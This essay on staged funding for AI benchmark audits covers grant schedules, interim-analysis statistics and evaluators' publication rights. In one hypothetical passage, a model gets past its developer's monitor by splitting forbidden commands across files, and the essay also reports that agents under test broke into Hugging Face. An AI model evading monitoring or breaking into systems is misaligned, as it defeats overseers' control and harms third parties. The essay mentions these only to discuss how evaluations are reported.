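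The argument is weaker when the pilot finds nothing. If 49 of the 700 items were faulty, a random sample of 40 would still miss all of them about one time in twenty. The larger audit could distinguish that benchmark from one with no faulty items, and the difference matters a great deal, especially if the best models' scores are only a few points apart.

The agreement can name a second benchmark and, if the pilot results are very bad, let the funder move the remaining payments to an audit of that benchmark by the same team. The team then earns about the same whether it finds 19 faults or 20. It might still prefer a quick, alarming paper, so somebody outside the team should check a sample of its judgements before anyone acts on the fault count.

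### What happens when people may lose their funding

*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) tested the threat of termination in laboratory experiments at Harvard Business School with a total of 379 subjects. In the main experiment, each subject ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds. A letter from the previous manager described a reasonably profitable strategy in the business district. The best strategy was to sell at the school, but subjects who moved there also had to change the recipe and the price to do well.

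One group earned half of the profits from the last ten rounds and nothing from the first ten, so early failures did not reduce their pay. A second group had the same terms, but the experiment would end after ten rounds for anyone whose profits were below 800 francs (the laboratory's play money). A third group faced the same cutoff, but anyone who fell below it would get 250 francs in severance pay.

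| | No threat | Threat of termination | Threat with severance pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices outside the business district, first ten rounds | 82% | 47% | 59% |
| Subjects cut off after ten rounds | None | 18% | 27% |
| Remaining subjects at the best location in the last round | 80% | 45% | 65% |

The threat made people stay with the strategy they knew. Severance pay seems to have helped, but the evidence is weaker. The shares in the last row leave out subjects who had been cut off. When Ederer and Manso included everybody and compared locations after ten rounds, the threat still clearly did harm, but the benefit of severance pay was too small to distinguish from chance.

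The harm also depended on where the threshold was set. Subjects could reach 800 francs without leaving the business district, so staying there was the safe choice. A threshold that only explorers could reach might have had a different effect.

Most of a benchmark audit consists of applying the same definition to every item, and a milestone that keeps reviewers doing so is useful. But an auditor should also look for kinds of fault that nobody has thought of, perhaps by trying to write an unsafe response that the scoring rule would pass. This search may find nothing, so a team whose next payment depends only on the number of items it has reviewed will be tempted to skip it, much as the subjects under threat stayed in the business district. The milestone can require a certain number of hours of searching, with notes, regardless of what the search finds.

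Subjects who earned a fixed wage, with no reward at the end, also did worse than those who got a share of later profits. Only 60% of the fixed-wage group finished at the best location, and they kept poorer records. This somewhat supports holding back part of an audit grant until the end, although people playing for an average of $24 may not behave like professionals with reputations to protect.

*Incentives and Creativity*, a working paper by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009, revised 2011), compares two ways of funding American life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a nonprofit, typically appoints researchers for five years, lets them change direction and is lenient at the first review. If it ends an appointment, it pays for two more years while the researcher looks for other money. The usual NIH grant lasts three to five years, pays for a specific project and is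 harder to renew after a failure.

Azoulay and colleagues mainly compared changes in the output of 69 researchers whom HHMI had appointed in 1993–1995 and 348 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who relied mostly on NIH. They gave more weight to prizewinners who resembled the HHMI researchers. They estimated that an HHMI appointment increased a researcher's papers by 39% and nearly doubled the number among the most-cited 1% in the field. HHMI researchers also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment, which is consistent with their taking more risks.

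HHMI did not choose its researchers at random, so its committees may have been good at spotting people who were about to do important work. HHMI also gave them more money, and per dollar they published no more papers than researchers with NIH funding. Even if the whole effect is real, it came from a package of longer terms, more freedom and better feedback, and nobody can say how much the longer terms contributed.

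These results matter more for evaluation organisations than for a single audit. The gap between the two groups of scientists did not appear until four or five years after appointment, whereas the invented audit lasts six months. An evaluator developing new ways to test models may well need a funder as patient as HHMI, and some foundations come closer to that with general-support grants, but a team counting faults in 700 items mostly needs to finish the count. Highly cited papers are also a poor measure of an auditor's success, because a dull report that finds a benchmark sound may be correct and still attract few citations.

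HHMI's two extra years of funding give a researcher time to close a laboratory in an orderly way or find another funder. An audit team whose funding stops after the pilot needs a few weeks of the same protection.

### Small first grants from regrantors

Regrantors in AI safety often fund a project in stages without committing to later grants. They make a small grant, see what happens, and then make another or leave the project to larger funders. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants, totaling $5.1 million, to 201 projects. One regrantor, Joel Becker, gave AI Digest, which makes interactive demonstrations of AI, $20,000 in July 2025, two grants of $10,000 in October and $32,000 in December. Another regrantor told AI Digest that he was giving it $10,000 and might well give more later.

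In a fundraising post for its 2026 programme, Manifund describes several small grants that came before much larger ones. Robert Long received $7,200 in October 2023 for five weeks of research on AI consciousness. A year later he founded Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2 million. The research group Timaeus started with $143,000 from four regrantors in August 2023. It later merged with Resolution and received $160 million from Coefficient Giving.

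Manifund chose these examples to attract donors. It doesn't say how many of its small grants failed, so the examples can't show how well a first grant predicts later success. But they show that a few thousand dollars can be enough to find out whether a project is worth a year of work.

This form of staging is the most flexible for the funder, which can stop funding without giving a reason, but the least secure for the team. Several entries in Manifund's index are for "bridge funding", money that keeps a project going until its next grant. Lyptus Research, a young AI safety group in Sydney, received $150,000 in bridge funding in April 2026.

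When a grant is staged informally, later funding can also depend on what the evaluation finds, even if nobody intended it to. A team hoping for a second grant has a reason to produce something its regrantor will find exciting, which a sound benchmark may not be. The regrantors may feel a similar pressure, since Manifund plans to top up the budgets of those who are "making exciting grants".

A written promise of later payments would reduce this uncertainty, but Manifund's index doesn't list milestones or release conditions. An outsider can see that a project on offensive cyber evaluations received $41,000 in January 2026, but not whether the money came all at once or what the team had to do to receive it. NIH's published rules are therefore a more useful model for an audit team, even though they were written for much larger projects.

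### A schedule for the 700-item audit

The team plans to review a random 248 of the 700 items for $120,000. It can draw 40 of the 248 at random for a pilot and review the other 208 afterwards. The funder sets aside the whole sum when it signs and pays it in four parts.

| When | Payment | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Signing | $21,000 | Both sides have signed |
| End of week 8 | $50,000 | The pilot is complete and has passed a quality check |
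| About week 15 | $37,000 | The team has delivered judgements on 104 of the remaining 208 items |
| About week 26 | $12,000 | The report and judgements are public, whatever the finding |
| End of week 8, if the funder stops | $12,000, in place of all later payments | The team has delivered the 40 pilot judgements |

The first payment covers two reviews of each pilot item ($12,000), a third reviewer for disputed items ($1,200), training ($4,000), and model runs and automated screening ($2,100). Another $1,700, taken from the reserve, pays for ten hours of searching for unexpected kinds of fault and a short pilot report.

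The second payment covers reviews of about 150 items, but the team can claim the third after 104. The team therefore has about three weeks of funded work left while the funder checks the file and sends the money. The third payment covers the remaining reviews, the benchmark maker's right of reply and the rest of the reserve.

The last payment equals the budget for analysis, writing and publication, so the team has to do that work before the money for it arrives. The reserve can cover the delay, but if the reviews have used it up, the funder should pay half of the last tranche when the team finishes a draft, so that the team can afford to complete and publish the report.

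The close-out money pays for 50 hours of writing and publishing the pilot ($5,000), the maker's reply to any faults in it ($1,000), and 30 hours of cancelled work for each main reviewer ($6,000). If the funder stopped at that point, it would have spent $33,000 and kept $87,000.

The conditions could read:

> By the end of week 6, the team will deliver its written definition of a fault, two independent judgements with reasons for each of 40 randomly drawn items, a record of the hours spent, and notes from ten hours of searching for other kinds of fault. It will send its verdicts to (name), whom both sides have accepted, and everything else to the funder. (Name) will check eight randomly chosen items and report whether the judgements follow the written definition. The funder will decide by the end of week 8 whether to continue, and if it misses that deadline, it will pay the second tranche.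 It may stop only if the team has not delivered the pilot, if judgements on more than two of the eight items do not follow the definition, or if the two reviewers disagreed on more than 16 of the 40 items. It may not stop because of the number of faults or a change in its priorities. If reviews take longer than 1.5 hours on average, the two sides will reduce the sample to fit the budget. (Name) will tell the funder only whether the pilot found 20 or more faults. If it did, the funder may move the remaining payments to an audit of (second benchmark), and the team will still publish the pilot. If the funder stops after the team has delivered the 40 judgements, it will pay $12,000 within two weeks, and the team will publish the pilot and say why the audit ended. Otherwise, the funder will pay the final $12,000 within two weeks after the team posts its report and all its judgements on a public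 website. That payment does not depend on the findings, on acceptance by a journal or on the agreement of the benchmark's maker.

The funder pays separately for the quality check, which costs about $1,200 at the reviewers' rates. The check also protects the team by making it harder for the funder to dismiss an unwelcome result as bad work.

The third clause provides for automatic payment because funders are busy and a late decision does them very little harm. During the pilot, each reviewer works about ten hours a week, so a two-week wait is tolerable. If the wait grew to two months, the team might have to find and train new reviewers.

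The seventh clause defines publication as posting on a website because the team can do that by itself. If payment required journal publication, the team's last $12,000 would depend on editors' preference for striking findings.

The cheaper, 85-item version of the audit, at $57,850, doesn't need such an elaborate arrangement. A 40-item pilot would be almost half of the reviewing, so stopping there would save little. The funder would do better to pay about $50,000 at the start and the rest on publication.

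## Designing a study that is funded in stages

Researchers running a clinical trial sometimes analyse the results before the last patient has finished, to decide whether to continue. Statisticians call this an interim analysis. A funder who reads the results of an audit team's pilot before releasing the next tranche is, in effect, also carrying out an interim analysis.

A funding decision made partway through a study is more likely to add bias if it depends on the results. Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, set aside checks on how a trial is running, such as how many people the staff have screened, because these are much less likely to add bias. A funder who asks whether the team has finished 40 items, and how long they took, is making that kind of check, but asking how many of the 40 were faulty is an interim analysis.

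### Testing the same question twice

A significance test calculates the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one in the data. Researchers usually claim a difference if this probability, called the p-value, is below 5%. When there is no real difference, they will therefore make a false claim, or false positive, in 5% of studies.

That figure assumes one test. Suppose an audit team wants to know whether faults are more common among a benchmark's English items than its Spanish ones, when in fact they are equally common. The team tests after half of the items. If it finds a difference, it stops and reports it. Otherwise, it tests again at the end, which adds another chance of a false positive. If the two tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. Because the second test reuses the first half of the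 data, the chance is lower, at 8.3%, according to SISCER's *Interim Monitoring* (2023), notes from a University of Washington course on clinical trials. With five evenly spaced tests it rises to 14.2%, a figure the textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* credits to a 1969 paper by Armitage and colleagues.

Testing after a small pilot and again at the end produces more false positives than testing halfway and at the end, because the pilot makes up less of the final data. Testing after 40 of 248 items and again at the end would give a false positive slightly more than 9% of the time.

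The usual remedy is a stricter threshold for each test. Pocock's correction uses the same threshold at every look. The O'Brien–Fleming correction is very strict early on and close to the ordinary 5% at the end. For two looks, the p-value has to fall below these thresholds:

| | At half of the data | At the end | Overall false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.05 | 0.05 | 8.3% |
| Pocock | 0.0294 | 0.0294 | 5% |
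| O'Brien–Fleming | 0.0052 | 0.0480 | 5% |

Pocock's correction makes it easier to stop early, but its stricter final threshold requires a larger study. *Sequential Analysis* gives an example of an experiment that needs 172 participants with a single test. It would need up to 190 with a Pocock-type rule and still 172 with an O'Brien–Fleming-type rule. If the effect is as large as the researchers expected, the average falls to about 132 with the Pocock-type rule and 149 with the O'Brien–Fleming-type rule, because some experiments stop halfway. SISCER notes that Pocock later recommended against his own procedure. The O'Brien–Fleming correction is probably the better choice for an audit too, since reviewers are still learning the definition of a fault when they judge the first items.

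Both corrections assume that the first look comes exactly halfway through the study, but funders rarely make their decision at that point. Lan and DeMets solved this in 1983 with alpha spending, where researchers decide in advance how to spread the permitted 5% false-positive rate over the study, then calculate each threshold from the amount of data they have when they look. They can look early or late, provided the results so far don't influence the timing. For a look at 40 of 248 items, the O'Brien–Fleming version gives a p-value threshold of about one in twenty million. In practice, 40 items can't produce a p-value that small, so the pilot can't settle the question.

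The hypothetical audit of 700 safety items needs none of these corrections if it only estimates the share of faulty items and the funder continues whatever the pilot finds. The audit then doesn't test for a difference, and looking at the pilot results doesn't affect the final estimate. The team would need a correction if it wanted to test a claim such as "more than 5% of the items are faulty" and was willing to announce the result after the pilot. The simplest option is to test the claim once, at the end of the audit.

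A team that doesn't know when its money will run out can also use "anytime-valid" confidence intervals, which hold no matter when the analyst stops. Ordinary intervals can fail if an analyst keeps checking them and stops when they look good. *CELEUS* (2026), a method for evaluating language models, uses anytime-valid intervals. They are usually wider than ordinary intervals for the same number of items.

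A study can also stop when its estimate is precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that ends a model evaluation once the interval around the score is narrow enough. In nine validation runs, the tool cut 57% to 97% of the planned trials, and the scores differed from those of the full runs by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. It is designed to stop later when a model almost never succeeds, because one rare success may be what the evaluators most need to see. Auditors should be just as careful about stopping early when a benchmark appears almost free of faults. The tool mostly saves computing, whereas most of the invented audit's budget pays for human reviewers.

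### A pilot with a pass mark

The grant agreement for the invented audit doesn't let the funder stop funding it because of the number of faults found. Suppose it did, and the funder released the second tranche only if the 40-item pilot found at least five faults. Suppose also that 10% of the benchmark's items are faulty, so the pilot would find four on average.

The chance of finding exactly $x$ faults is

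$$P(X=x)=\binom{40}{x}(0.1)^x(0.9)^{40-x}$$

which gives 1.5% for no faults, 6.6% for one, 14.2% for two, 20.0% for three and 20.6% for four. These add up to 62.9%, so the audit continues about 37% of the time. (The formula treats each item as a separate draw. Allowing for the fact that there are only 700 items hardly changes the answer.)

Across 1,000 such pilots, teams find about 4,000 faults in total. The 629 pilots that stop account for about 1,775 of these, or 2.8 each, which is 7% of 40 items. The 371 that continue account for the other 2,225, or 6.0 each, which is 15%. The true rate is 10%, so the average result is too high among pilots that win more money and too low among those that stop, even though every team judges its items correctly and every sample is random.

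If readers see only the successful pilots, perhaps in talks or the next grant application, they will think the problem is 50% larger than it is. If those teams go on to judge all 248 items, the later items dilute the pilots' lucky results, and the final estimates average about 10.5%, which is close enough to the true rate that the error can be ignored.

The missing audits are a bigger problem when benchmarks differ in quality. Suppose 100 benchmarks have 5% faulty items and another 100 have 20%. The pilot would lead to full audits of about four of the better benchmarks and 93 of the worse ones. Each full audit would be roughly right about its own benchmark, but a reader who averaged them would conclude that 19% of items are faulty, when the true average across all 200 benchmarks is 12.5%.

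Publishing every result fixes most of this, but averaging the results without weighting them creates an error in the other direction. In the example where every benchmark has 10% faulty items, the mean of all the final estimates, including the stopped pilots, is about 8.4%. Drug trials have the same problem. *Unbiased estimation for response adaptive clinical trials* describes a design that treats 13 patients and continues to 34 only if at least four respond. *What inference for two-stage phase II trials?* explains that the estimated response rate is too low on average because a trial whose first group does badly by chance ends before more patients can correct the result. For the benchmarks, dividing total faults by total items, instead of averaging percentages, gives the longer audits more weight and brings the figure back to almost 10%.

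Trials that stop early because of good results can greatly overstate the effect. In one simulation in *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* (2022), the true effect was 0.10, but the average estimate was 0.188 in the 15% of trials that stopped early.

A Bayesian statistician could reasonably ignore the stopping rule when all the data are public. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior belief about how common faults are and updates it with the items the team has judged, so the answer doesn't depend on why the team stopped. This doesn't help a reader who never sees the stopped pilots, because the reader's prior belief about benchmarks would come from the same biased set of published audits.

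Medical researchers have warned against using pilots this way for the simpler reason that small samples are unreliable. *Should treatment effects be estimated in pilot and feasibility studies?* concludes that effect estimates from small pilots should not be used in a formal decision to proceed, except perhaps alongside solid earlier evidence. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* adds that a significant pilot result is likely to mislead researchers if it is their only reason to go ahead. It also notes that pilot testing improves the chance of winning a grant, so researchers have some reason to ignore the warning.

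### Which questions and items come first

A pass mark affects the team's plans before anyone collects data. Little direct evidence exists on how staged funding changes AI evaluations, so this part of the argument rests mostly on reasoning about incentives.

The order of the items is the easiest thing to manipulate. Suppose an automated screen flags 100 of the 700 items, and 40 of those are faulty. A team that starts with the flagged items will find about 16 faults in its first 40, even if the rate for the whole benchmark is only 10%, and the funder will think the benchmark is much worse than it is. A team may do this without meaning to deceive anyone, because starting with the suspicious items feels efficient.

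Starting with easy items misleads the funder about cost. If the first 40 items take 45 minutes each, the funder may expect each reviewer to need 156 hours for the remaining 208. But if the average for all 248 is 1.5 hours, each reviewer will need 342 hours for the remaining items, and a team funded on the pilot's estimate will run out of money before it finishes.

A short first tranche can also worsen the choice of tasks. An evaluator that has to show something by week 8 will prefer tests that a model can finish in minutes to projects that take it days, although the long tasks may reveal the most about a dangerous capability. Cost already favors short tasks. Pilditch notes that a single task in some agent benchmarks can use hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens, and that such costs influence what gets tested.

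Some questions can be answered only with the full funding. Suppose the 700 items are half in English and half in Spanish, and the team wants to compare their fault rates. If about 10% of the items are faulty, a pilot with 20 items in each language measures the difference to within about 18 percentage points, which is too imprecise to be useful. The full sample measures it to within about 6. A team that fears losing its second tranche will tend to drop the comparison from the proposal and promise a list of faults instead, because even a short list looks like progress.

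A funder can protect such questions by agreeing in advance that the pilot won't answer them. The pilot then only has to show that the work is feasible, for instance, that reviewers can apply the definition of a fault consistently in the time available.

### Models that change between payments

Benchmark items stay the same unless their maker changes them, but the models being tested may change or disappear. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) describes a study that named fifteen models. The researchers took measurements between 30 May and 11 June 2026. When they checked again on 17 August, ten models were gone, so nobody could repeat the study as specified, though the raw outputs survived. The check also showed that a slow model can look unavailable, because some newer models reason for longer than a test program's time limit.

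The hypothetical audit lasts six months, so losses on that scale could easily affect it. They would also affect many other studies at once, because researchers mostly use models from a few suppliers. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) cites a review of more than 4,600 studies of language models in clinical medicine, in which ChatGPT and related OpenAI models made up about 66% of the models tested.

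A model can also change while keeping its name. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) cites research on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which versions released three months apart in 2023 differed by as much as 60% in how well they recognised prime numbers. It adds that a company may update other software around the model without telling users.

A model update between stages can affect even a benchmark audit, because reviewers check how the scoring rules handle real responses. For example, a rule might pass any response that contains a warning. In March, the model gives a warning followed by harmful instructions, and the reviewer sees the unsafe response pass and marks the item as faulty. By May, the developer has updated the model and it refuses, so another reviewer sees nothing wrong with a similar item. The fault rate appears to fall between the first and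 second stages, even though the benchmark hasn't changed.

The team can avoid this at no extra cost by collecting and storing responses to all 700 items in the first week, because the first payment already covers the model runs. The reviewers then judge the same set of responses in March and in August.

Testing a model's abilities takes more than a week. If a model solves 40% of the tasks in the first stage and 55% in the second, the developer may have updated it, or the evaluators may have become better at eliciting its abilities. To help tell which, the evaluators can repeat some first-stage tasks on the current model with the original prompts and tools. They can also test an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download and keep, in both stages. If the unchanged open-weight model's score also rises, the cause is probably the testing method.

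*Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) recommends including an open model because it will still be available if a company withdraws its commercial model. It also recommends that journals and conferences require researchers to report the version, access date and output settings of any commercial model, along with the prompts and sample logs. For a staged study, complete logs are better than samples because nobody knows beforehand which response a later reviewer will question.

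### Stopping for futility

Sometimes a study should stop because continuing would achieve nothing, which trial statisticians call futility. Ciolino and colleagues explain that an interim analysis that can end a trial only for futility doesn't increase false positives, contrary to a common misconception. But it makes the trial more likely to miss a real effect, and it can bias the estimate toward zero. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* found the same trade-off in simulations. When researchers stopped for futility without adjusting the design, there were too few false positives and much less power to detect a real difference.

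One meaning of futility in an audit is that faults appear to be rare. That is a poor reason to stop, because a small pilot can't establish a low fault rate. SISCER makes a similar point about treatments already in use, where only a convincing null result will change doctors' practice. The same applies to a benchmark that developers already quote.

The second meaning of futility is that the work isn't going well enough to produce an answer. SISCER calls this operational futility, and examples from medicine include slow recruitment and patients who drop out. The grant agreement has a good rule of this kind, which lets the funder stop if the two reviewers disagree on more than 16 of the 40 pilot items. The budget is based on disagreement on one item in five, and at that rate the rule would stop the audit only about one time in a thousand. If the reviewers' answers were no better than coin tosses,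 they would disagree half the time, and the rule would stop the audit about 87% of the time.

The rule still depends partly on the findings, however. Reviewers will disagree more about a benchmark full of borderline items than about one that is clearly sound or clearly broken, so the rule will stop more audits of contested benchmarks. The team should publish those pilots too, since persistent disagreement between trained reviewers suggests that the scoring rules are ambiguous.

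Ciolino and colleagues advise trial boards to treat interim rules as guidance rather than as binding, because a board may know something a rule doesn't account for. Stricter rules make sense for an audit grant, because a funder may prefer one result, whereas a trial's monitoring board is meant to be impartial. The agreement therefore allows the funder to stop only for a listed reason, but doesn't require it to stop when one applies.

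The agreement allows the money to be moved to a second benchmark if the pilot finds 20 or more faults. This option is an interim analysis of the results, and it can introduce a small bias. If a quarter of all items are faulty, fewer than one pilot in a thousand will reach 20 faults. If half are faulty, more than half of pilots will reach 20, and the average fault rate measured in those pilots will be about 55%. A five-point error hardly matters for a benchmark with so many faults, but the pilot report should state the rule so that nobody quotes the figure as exact.

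### Who may look at the results

In a clinical trial, an outside board of three to nine experts sees the interim results and keeps them from the study team. In an audit, the reviewer who decides on payment should see even less than that board does. The shared log of finished items and hours is enough to decide on payment, and a funder who doesn't know the fault count can't act on it.

The SISCER notes contain an objection to this. In a trial of drugs for irregular heartbeats, the monitoring board chose not to know which group of patients was receiving the drug. The lecturers call this ill-advised because people who don't know which group a result favors rely on their own expectations instead. But that board had to protect patients and couldn't weigh harm against benefit without knowing who had taken the drug, whereas nobody is harmed if a benchmark audit runs for another four months.

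Somebody still has to check the quality of the judgements, which requires seeing some of them. In the invented agreement, a named expert accepted by both sides does this. However, the team sends the expert only its verdicts and sends everything else to the funder, including the reviewers' reasons and the notes from the search for unusual kinds of fault. The funder could guess the result from those reasons and notes, so they should go to the expert instead.

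### A protocol for the 700-item audit

Before the first payment, the team should publicly deposit a dated protocol that states the question, the method and the planned analysis. In the first draft of the agreement, the written definition of a fault was due at the end of week 6. By then the reviewers would have seen all the pilot items and could have shaped the definition around them. The team already needed a draft definition to time its six trial items, so finishing it earlier takes only a little unpaid work.

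The next step is to put all 700 items in a single random order. The first 40 are the pilot, the third payment is due when the next 104 are finished, and another 104 complete the sample. Whenever the money stops, the items already judged are a random sample of the benchmark, provided that the reviewers haven't skipped any. Reviewers might leave the hard items for later, so only items finished in sequence should count toward a payment.

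With that order, the team has something to publish at every stage. The margins below are approximate and for 95% confidence.

| Items judged | Margin if half of all items are faulty | Margin if a tenth are faulty | Chance of finding nothing if 14 of the 700 are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15 points | 9 points | 44% |
| 144 | 7 points | 4 points | 4% |
| 248 | 5 points | 3 points | 0.2% |

The pilot alone can distinguish a badly broken benchmark from a mostly sound one, and it gives the maker specific faults to fix. Its record of hours and disagreements would also help the next team price an audit. *A tutorial on pilot studies* says that many pilots in medicine are never published, often because their authors emphasise statistical significance when the purpose was to test feasibility. The team should therefore begin its pilot report with the hours spent and the agreement between reviewers,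 then give the fault rate with its wide margin of error.

The protocol could read:

> We will estimate what share of the 700 items in version (number) of (benchmark) would fail a safe response or pass an unsafe one, using the attached definition of a fault. After depositing this protocol, we will use the (public lottery) numbers of (date) to put the items in random order. We will judge items 1–40, 41–144 and 145–248 in turn, without skipping any. In the first week we will save a copy of the benchmark and collect responses to every item from (dated version of model A), (dated version of model B) and (open-weight model C). Reviewers will use only these responses, and we will keep the prompts, settings and complete logs. After item 40 we may revise the definition once, with the approval of (name). If we do, we will judge the first 40 items again and publish both sets of judgements. Eight of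 the first 40 items will reappear, unmarked, among the later ones to check whether our standards have changed. We will compare the English and Spanish items once, after item 248. The audit may stop early only for the reasons in the grant agreement. If it does, we will publish all our judgements and the reason.

The lottery numbers prevent either side from trying several random orders and keeping the one it likes. If the fault rate rises in the second stage, the saved responses rule out a change in the models, and the eight repeated items show whether the reviewers have become stricter. If they haven't, the most likely explanation is chance, because a random order gives each stage a similar mix of items.

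Allowing one revision lets the team fix a definition that the pilot has shown to be unclear, without letting it keep changing the definition until it likes the count. Judging the first 40 items again should take each reviewer about half an hour per item and cost $4,000 in all, and the eight repeats would cost $2,400. The reserve has $14,300 left after the pilot, so doing both would leave $7,900.

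## Agreeing on publication rights before the work starts

The protocol for the invented audit promises that the team will publish all its judgements. The team can keep that promise only if nobody else can block publication, so it should find out who has that power before signing anything. Outsiders can rarely learn this afterwards. Brundage and colleagues write that developers usually share non-public information under one-off contracts whose terms the public seldom sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments.

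### Who can stop or change a report

An evaluator who wants to test an unreleased model needs access from the developer, and has to sign a confidentiality agreement to get it. The agreement's definition of "confidential" determines what the evaluator can publish later. The developer can also keep a subject out of the report by excluding it from the study. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. MINT reports that three outside researchers investigated under a scope, agreed with OpenAI, that excluded the question of how the behaviour arose during training. The exclusion is public, so readers at least know that the investigation did not cover that question.

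A grant agreement may require the funder's approval before publication. The maker of a benchmark can restrict publication through the licence, which may, for example, let anyone run the benchmark but forbid reprinting the items. An auditor then couldn't show readers a faulty item. If the items are private, the maker can set any condition a developer could.

Evaluators also hold back their own work. Under Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), every new project starts at the highest level of secrecy, and staff must justify lowering it. METR tells its staff not to use non-public information when commenting on developers. It even warns them against confirming that METR lacks access to something, because if METR denied testing four companies' models and declined to comment on a fifth's, listeners could guess that it had tested the fifth's.

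Suppose a draft report states that a model got past its developer's monitoring software in 6 of 20 attempts by splitting forbidden commands across several files. If the developer only has the right to check the draft for confidential facts, it can ask the evaluator to cut the part about splitting commands, because that reveals how the monitor works, but the report will still include the figure of 6 out of 20. A right to comment lets the developer object that two of the attempts ran against an outdated monitor, and the evaluator decides whether to change the figure. A right to delay lets the developer hold the sentence back for a while, perhaps until engineers have fixed the monitor. A veto lets it keep the whole report from the public.

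The wording of a right matters more than its name. A right to check for confidential facts amounts to a veto if the agreement defines the results themselves as confidential. A right to delay publication also amounts to a veto if it has no end date.

A developer's veto over publication can mislead readers even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability that a short test misses 30% of the time. A developer that commissions four such tests will get at least one null result about 76% of the time, if the misses are independent. It can approve that report and block the others, so readers see only a competent, truthful report of a null result.

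Some arrangements give developers this choice openly. When Scale AI became the first outside evaluator for the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), it announced that developers could test with Scale and then choose whether to share the results with the institute. This option may well persuade more developers to have their models tested. But if they choose after seeing their scores, the results the institute receives will be skewed toward favorable ones.

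### AEF-1 and the terms developers offer

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has a standard for this kind of work called AEF-1. SecureBio, which helped develop the standard, lists its requirements under five headings: sufficient access and resources, minimal conflicts of interest, autonomy in the analysis, transparent methods and results, and protection of sensitive information. SecureBio also describes how it meets each one.

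SecureBio asks developers for a version of the model close to the one they will release, and for another without safety filters or safety training. If its access was too limited to judge something relevant, it says so in its public report. To protect its independence, it discloses its funding and other possible conflicts of interest, lets no developer have financial or organisational control over its research, and refuses any engagement in which funding depends on the results. It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and the writing.

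The developer sees SecureBio's report before publication and can identify confidential business information for removal, but it has no authority to remove unfavourable findings. If SecureBio redacts anything, it tells readers whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions. These terms would be stronger if they named somebody to settle disputes, since a developer could claim that an embarrassing result reveals confidential information about its product.

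OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) is unusually open about what outside testers sign. It says OpenAI reviews and approves their publications to protect confidential information and ensure factual accuracy. The contract excerpts in the appendix give OpenAI broader control than those purposes require. Testers may use their work for non-commercial research and publication, but only after OpenAI has approved the text in writing. The excerpts set no deadline for OpenAI's answer and don't limit its reasons for refusing, so on paper OpenAI can veto any publication.

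OpenAI's veto is stronger because the contract defines confidential information to include the tester's own work product and the outputs of any model that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date. Testers often work on an early version that differs from the one released to the public, so their results may stay confidential after the launch. The terms of the agreement are also confidential. A tester under this contract could not tell readers about the veto without OpenAI's permission, which is one reason the published excerpts are valuable.

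Another excerpt ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. It uses different names for the parties, so it may come from a different kind of agreement. Two years is a long wait when companies can withdraw models within months.

OpenAI does approve reports. It lists METR's and Irregular's on GPT-5 and Apollo's on o1 as examples, and SecureBio has published its own report on GPT-5.5. But nobody outside OpenAI can know how many reports it refused to approve, if any. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) in a survey that it also includes outside findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". These terms may have changed, because OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would review its approach to outside testing.

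The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how the forum's member companies use outside assessors. It says assessors should provide independent judgement, a clear method and comprehensive reporting of results, while developers should provide only the minimum information necessary, under confidentiality agreements. It doesn't address who may publish the report, and the forum lists protocols for sharing findings as one of the subjects that need more work. The document is therefore a good guide to doing the study, but it doesn't help an assessor negotiate what happens afterwards. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) has the same gap. It recommends detailed reports "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns" without addressing who decides when a concern is serious enough.

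OpenAI, Apollo and SecureBio all rule out fees that depend on the results. This rule is worth having, but a developer gives up little by accepting it if the developer can still refuse to let the evaluator publish.

### Three arrangements in practice

#### METR's 2026 reports

For its Frontier Risk Report, METR let the four companies redact non-public facts about themselves but did not let them approve the text. It first wrote a private report for each company, then sent all four a draft of the public report a week before publication. In response, it made minor corrections and additions.

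METR's summary, which backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* reposted, describes the companies as having "no editorial control". This is accurate about METR's wording and conclusions, but the companies did control much of the evidence that readers saw. METR tried to make up for this by stating near the top of the report that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Some interesting supporting details were removed without a note because METR didn't consider them important enough.

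A reader can infer that the conclusions are METR's own and that METR knew of no hidden fact that would overturn them. But the remaining examples may not be typical, and a fifth company may have taken part and then used its right to leave silently.

METR's next exercise put more strain on this kind of agreement. Between August and October 2026, its staff studied how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. According to METR's redaction statement, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reposted in German, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR published its overall conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR added a table of the evidence it could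 and could not discuss, and warned that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that redactions limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions also covered the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress.

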